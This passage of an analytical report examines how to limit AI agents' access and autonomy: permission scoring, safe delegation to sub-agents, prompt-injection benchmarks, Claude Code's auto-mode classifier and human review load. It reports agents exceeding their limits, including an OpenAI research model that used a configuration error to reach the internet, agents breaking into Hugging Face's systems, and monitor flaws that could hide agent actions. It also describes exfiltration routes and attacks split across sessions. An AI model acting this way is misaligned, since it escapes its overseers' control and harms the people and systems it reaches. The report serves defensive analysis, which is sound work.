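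The result also depends on how the threshold is defined, and the text is inconsistent about this. In one passage, an influence is high-impact only if it is greater than θ, while the definition of the graph and the pseudocode require at least θ. Three of the four arrows are exactly θ, including those in both collusion cases. Under "greater than", those three would disappear and the analysis would report only the two agents that exceed the budget. Parisel probably intends "at least", since the definition and the pseudocode agree. But a company that rounded its threshold up to 0.22 would also miss both cases of collusion.

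### Where the measure goes wrong

A deeper problem is that the arrow from the requester to the decider reaches the threshold only because the decider can read the deployment policy in Engineering, which is not what unlocks the release. If the company withdrew that permission, the greatest distance between what the requester writes and what the decider reads would fall to 0.055. The arrow and the finding of collusion would both disappear, even though the requester could still give false evidence to the agent that rules on its access.

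The two agents in the invoice company have the same problem. If all their resources belong to Finance, no two of those resources can be more than 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart. With Parisel's threshold, there would be no arrow between the agents, so the analysis would never check them for collusion. The company could lower the threshold but would then have more arrows to review.

If the company filed the supplier register under Legal, because suppliers sign contracts, the register's distance from the payment system would be 0.875 at the same sensitivity, and both agents would exceed the budget. But an attacker could redirect the same payments whichever department kept the register. An organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to fraud within a department, though it is a reasonable guide to access that spans unrelated departments.

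The measure also doesn't account for what an agent does to a resource. Reading and deleting the same database are at distance zero, so giving an agent permission to delete what it already reads doesn't raise its score. Parisel acknowledges this and proposes adding a severity scale later. The labels cover only confidentiality and integrity, so they don't record financial loss.

Approval makes no difference to the score either, because the model cannot represent a permission that applies only after someone agrees. An agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment scores the same as one that pays without approval. This differs greatly from OWASP's principle, which defines autonomy as acting without approval. A company could satisfy Parisel's conditions with agents that never consult anyone, provided their permissions were close together. Least autonomy in this sense limits what agents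 can reach and combine, but a company would still have to decide separately what they may do without approval.

There is little evidence of how well the theory works in practice, because it comes from a single author's preprint that reports no tests beyond the invented example. Parisel leaves for future work how to set θ and the budget, and how many of the findings would be correct. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) had already used this kind of distance to measure how widely a single identity's permissions spread, but not how agents' permissions combine. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) also argues that least privilege is insufficient when agents combine permissions, but instead proposes contracts that use current evidence to determine what an agent may do next.

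The calculation needs little computing power. For 100 agents with 50 permissions each, it compares at most about 25 million pairs of permissions. But people have to supply and update the tree, the labels, the approvals, and the lists of authorised influences and separated areas.

A company could get much of the benefit without the distances by listing every resource that one agent writes and another reads, then marking those that determine what the reading agent may do. The supplier register would be near the top of that list, whichever department owned it.

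### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Parisel's method suits agents whose permissions a company sets in advance. But an agent may hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent, while it works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that agents often pass on their authority in these handovers without explicitly narrowing it. A sub-agent that only has to fetch text for a summary might inherit permission to change files. The handover can also lose information about who asked for the work, so the credential identifies the program running the sub-agent but not the user.

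Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a scheme in which a sub-agent can never have more authority than its parent. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). Software outside the model calculates a sub-agent's scope from the parent's scope and a predefined scope for the sub-agent's role:

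(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and must obey the prohibitions of both. Suppose the invoice agent asks a document reader to examine a long delivery report. The invoice agent may read, send and pay, using the mailbox, the orders and the payment system. The reader's role allows it to read and write, using the mailbox, the orders and the contract archive. For this task, the reader may only read, and only from the mailbox and the orders. It can't open the archive because the invoice agent has no access to the archive, and it can't pay because its own role doesn't include payments.

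The prohibitions cover what the agents do together. If a session forbids combining reading confidential data with sending mail outside the company, the checker keeps one history for all the agents in the session, so the invoice agent can't avoid the rule by having the reader agent open the confidential file and then sending the mail itself. Limits on irreversible actions, cost and the number of handovers also pass down the chain, and what a parent agent has already used counts against its sub-agent's limits.

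Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach can't grow at any handover. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent is confined to that sub-agent's scope and remaining budget. But the reach may stay the same if the sub-agent's role is as broad as its parent's scope, so somebody still has to define narrow roles.

The program behaved as expected in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight handovers and included 76 that the program was supposed to refuse. Muruaga designed both the scheme and these tests, so the tests mainly show that the program follows its own rules. In a harder test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker controlled the model. Without the scheme, attempts to send out data or money succeeded in 75–100% of cases, depending on the setting. With the scheme, none succeeded. The success rate of attacks that made other unwanted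 changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Muruaga credits the first result to the forbidden combinations and the second to a separate check that each action fits the task declared at the start of the session. Both results provide little evidence about delegation, because these attacks targeted single agents.

The scheme reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval. It also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

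### What narrowing can't prevent

A sub-agent can inherit a mistake in its parent's permissions. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar scheme, in which each handover can only tighten the limits on a sub-agent's purpose, data, operations, destinations and number of further handovers. With a carefully limited initial grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added one outside web address to that grant for convenience, 30 succeeded. Every handover still followed the rules, but the initial grant was too broad.

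Their scheme does handle cancelled work well. Cancelling a parent's permissions also cancels those of all its sub-agents, so a sub-agent that resumes after the user has stopped the task can't finish it. If the only limit were a list of permitted tools, it could continue. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) goes further by separating the most that a sub-agent may ever do from what it may do at the moment. Trouble elsewhere in the chain could then restrict the sub-agent before anyone withdraws its credentials.

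Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a checker that ignores the content of messages can't stop an agent from sending a secret through a channel that the agent may use and outsiders can see. The agent, purpose, operation and destination are the same whether the message is harmless or not. In tests with several rounds of conversation, the scheme reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9. All nine were in code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post comments that outsiders could read. The invoice agent is less exposed to this problem because its mail tool sends only standard questions.

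Agents can also pass information to each other without transferring permissions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on sharing data between organisations, points out that a parent agent can look something up and paste it into its sub-agent's instructions. The sub-agent's limits restrict what it can obtain from the system, but not what its parent tells it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's *AgentCap* (2026) prevents messages from carrying authority. An agent can act on a request only with its own permission or one formally delegated to it in the same session. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. A supervising agent can delegate it to a worker, but the worker can't use it for another action or resource, make more payments or keep it for longer. In controlled tests, the system refused all nine attempts to expand delegated authority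 or reuse it in an unrelated session.

Using a permission and deciding who else to trust with it are separate skills. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore suggests rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside check for agents that can't judge whether others are competent or trustworthy. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, lets an agent grant permissions to its sub-agents but never to itself.

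None of these schemes would reliably stop the theft from the invoice company. The invoice agent has its own permission to pay. It gets no authority from the register agent that could be narrowed, and it needs none from a message. A ban on both changing a bank account and paying into it would work within one session, but the two agents work in different sessions, perhaps weeks apart. Muruaga lists attacks split across sessions among those the scheme lets through.

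The company can break the connection by removing the register agent's permission to change the register. The agent would instead write each proposed change to a queue, and a clerk would phone the supplier on the number already on file before entering a new bank account. If the company has 200 suppliers and each changes its bank every five years, the clerk makes about 40 calls a year, far fewer than the 900 small payments the invoice agent makes on its own each month.

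## The pressure to give agents more autonomy

The invoice company gives up little by limiting its agent, partly because the agent does the same job 1,000 times a month. Agents that do more varied work are harder to limit, and both their sellers and their users have reasons to let them work alone. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. People can test code before they rely on it, so they may trust an agent with code sooner than with payments or medical records.

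### Agents that need less attention

Suppose a programming task takes two hours by hand, and an agent can finish it in one. A programmer who spends that hour approving the agent's commands saves an hour. If she instead lets the agent run unsupervised and spends ten minutes checking the result, she saves 110 minutes, nearly twice as much, with the same model.

Companies that sell agents openly promote the convenience of fewer approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a setting that replaces many of these approvals with automatic checks. It calls the old default safe but says it means "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". InfoQ (2026) quotes Sid Chaudhary, head of product at Intempt, who welcomed the change because "You don't babysit it."

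Better models add to the pressure because they can finish longer tasks, which are the most tedious to watch. Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change came from the most ambitious uses.

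Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an outside estimate that its Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this measures difficulty rather than running time, so it isn't comparable with the length of a turn. A 50% success rate would also be a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less improved the results.

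The ability to work for longer also makes an agent more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models with this ability can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one of these models after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

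### Access that prevents failed tasks

The people who set up agents hear far more about limits that are too tight than about limits that are too loose, because when an agent lacks a permission it needs, the task stops and somebody complains. An unnecessary permission usually causes no trouble until something else goes wrong.

In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself were to request missing credentials or access. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for permission to open folders. An employee in that position has an obvious reason to grant access to everything at once.

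Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. It says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A strict default can therefore leave an agent with more agency than a moderate default would, if users remove the limits altogether to avoid interruptions.

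### The time that review takes

A faster agent also produces more work for people to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year, measured in completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after. To account for company-wide trends, they used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

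Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use accounts for an increase of about 46%, though they warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Across the company, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

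The company closed the gap mainly with automatic review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human review also became less thorough. Reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

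He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and the rate of follow-up repairs did not rise. These measures would miss many defects, security incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and a reviewer who prevents one disaster in two years would barely affect them. The company also had many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, so its gains were probably larger than most companies could expect.

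The decline in human attention extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all types of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviews with developers suggest that the growing number of pull requests leads teams to adopt AI review, rather than the other way round.

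The company's target measured output but not how well anyone checked it. He and his colleagues recommend also setting targets for how much of the output is reviewed and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code's users can approve each action themselves or have every action approved automatically. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, Anthropic found that those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

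Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting. But the figures don't show that watching prevents harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Part of the difference may also be that people who reach 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the start.

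On Anthropic's developer API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less as tasks become harder to judge. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, though such a rule would also make the agent it sells less attractive.

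### Replacing approvals with automatic checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when a user switches to auto mode instead of approving actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project. It sends most other actions, including commands and web requests, to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so neither the agent's justifications nor instructions on a hostile web page reach it directly.

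When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

Anthropic's main argument for this design is that ordinary approvals protect very little. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command or make a change. To test how carefully they look, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The reported figures imply this breakdown:

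| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the invoice company's clerk caught errors at the overall rate of 13.6%, instead of the 80% assumed earlier, review would be worth its cost only for payments above about €4,400, rather than €750.

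The testers were not risking their own code, so developers working on real projects may check more carefully. Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

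Auto mode performs worse on the mistakes that agents make while trying to help. Of 52 such actions from Anthropic's own use, the classifier missed 17%. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it seldom delays legitimate work.

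The classifier's miss rate for single actions doesn't measure the risk of a long session, because the agent may attempt a dangerous action more than once. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, and Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block.

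Whether auto mode reduces an agent's agency depends on how closely the user supervised the agent before. It tightens the limits for a user who had switched off most checks, because it ignores broad rules such as "allow any Python program" while it is on. But a user who read every command carefully loses a real safeguard. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for such a user, and advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

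The evidence also supports keeping a few well-chosen approvals. Users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They probably reject some of these plans out of preference rather than because they see a danger. Even so, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional decision about the whole task than to each of many requests to approve a single command.

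### Rivals and profits

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting called Auto-review. Once people can leave one product running unattended, a competitor that requires approval for every command seems slow, even if that safeguard is justified.

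Companies that use agents also compete with one another. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it ruled out that more productive teams adopted auto mode first, but a manager who reads that figure may still worry about falling behind competitors.

Competition can also improve safety. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test its own agents and OpenAI's with planted instructions, and published the comparison. Three Claude models in auto mode each resisted all 720 attacks, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of Anthropic's result. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new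 version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the figures.

The use of agents has grown faster than the profits attributed to AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports an online McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller companies it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI also stayed at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them more productive.

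The survey's question about profit covered all uses of AI, so it can't show whether agents pay for themselves. Gains may also take time: the company He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach its target. But the survey gives little support to the claim that a company must grant agents more freedom now or lose money.

In their survey, Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", companies that attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its effect as significant. These companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents in most business functions, and they were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. The results count against the idea that oversight keeps companies from using agents widely, but they don't show that oversight caused the profits. They are also self-reported and come from a firm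 that advises companies on AI.

### The case for keeping people involved

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for restraint. According to Anthropic's summary, it argues that risk grows with autonomy. The conclusion in its title also depends on judging that, at full autonomy, the added risk outweighs the benefit or that nobody can contain that risk.

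One reason to accept that judgement is that the reassuring evidence comes mostly from agents that people supervise. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A low rate of harm under those conditions is weak evidence that agents can safely make irreversible changes alone. As people supervise less, they lose the habit of checking, so a company may find it hard to restore human review after an accident.

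But risk depends on access as well as autonomy. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an unsupervised agent that has only a calculator. The argument is therefore much stronger for agents with wide access than for narrowly limited ones. It also doesn't help a company decide how much autonomy short of the maximum to allow, which is the decision most companies face.

Two US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contractor support. He preferred to give agents few privileges, monitor them continuously and have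 them report back to employees, and said he would not want to give an agent his own access rights.

Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than it seems. "In the loop" could mean approving every action or only reviewing the result, and Phogat also wanted agencies to define policies and workflows before using AI. But if he meant that people should approve each consequential action, Rojas's objection is practical and serious. A rule that requires more reviews than the staff can perform will produce the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted.

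Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security company Fortinet Federal, joined the same discussion. He recommended a gateway outside the model to monitor what goes into and comes out of an agent, and a way for employees to stop it. The advice is sensible, but it also favours the products that security companies sell. These companies gain when customers believe agents are dangerous, while a belief that approvals are useless helps the sellers of agents. Both beliefs can be true, but customers should give more weight to tests that neither side paid for. An independent repeat of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers would be useful.

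### When tighter access can replace approvals

Rojas's proposal assumes that an organisation can replace approvals with narrower access. This works when the narrower access removes the harm that the approval was meant to prevent, or makes it easy to undo. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because programmers can review and reverse those edits in the project's version history. If the invoice agent's mail tool can send only standard questions to registered suppliers, a clerk does not need to read each message. The agent can then act with more autonomy, and the company is safer than it would be with a tired clerk approving free text.

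Some limits add work without making the agent much safer. Suppose 50 invoices a month have to be checked against the warehouse's delivery records, and the company withholds those records from the agent to be safe. A clerk then spends ten minutes on each of these invoices, which costs €500 a month at €60 an hour. The restriction prevents little harm, because an agent that can send only standard questions has no easy way to pass the records to an outsider. The company would do better to let the agent read the records while keeping the strict limit on what it can send.

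A useful limit may also cost more to build than it saves. If an agent sends 100 questions a month and a clerk takes a minute to approve each, the approvals cost €100 a month. A restricted mail tool that costs €1,600 to build would pay for itself in 16 months. If the agent sends only two messages a month, approvals cost €2, which is much cheaper than building the tool. The cost of building limits also explains why they are harder to sustain for coding agents, which constantly encounter new commands and systems. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

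Restricting an agent's access can't always replace human review. A forged invoice for €50,000 may name a registered supplier and a real order, so only someone who examines it can tell that the company shouldn't pay. An agent that recommends which travellers border officers should search might need only to read records, but taking away its other permissions wouldn't make its recommendations fair or accurate. In such cases autonomy and restraint do conflict, and the organisation has to pay for careful review, accept the risk or use the agent for less of the work.

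### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted its own agents' autonomy at considerable cost. One of its research models had used a configuration error that month to gain limited access to the internet. The company then paused training and internal use of its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

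After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code. It wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the competitive side of that slowdown. Anthropic had argued days before that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and reporters at Axios wrote that OpenAI had been the one to "blink first".

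The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it had restarted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and internal use of its leading models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI first barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

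OpenAI therefore held its agents back for 11 days, then relied on narrower access to let them work again. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, OpenAI went further and said that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any such training. It described a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal it was still working towards.

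Outsiders have limited ways to check how well the new barriers work. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
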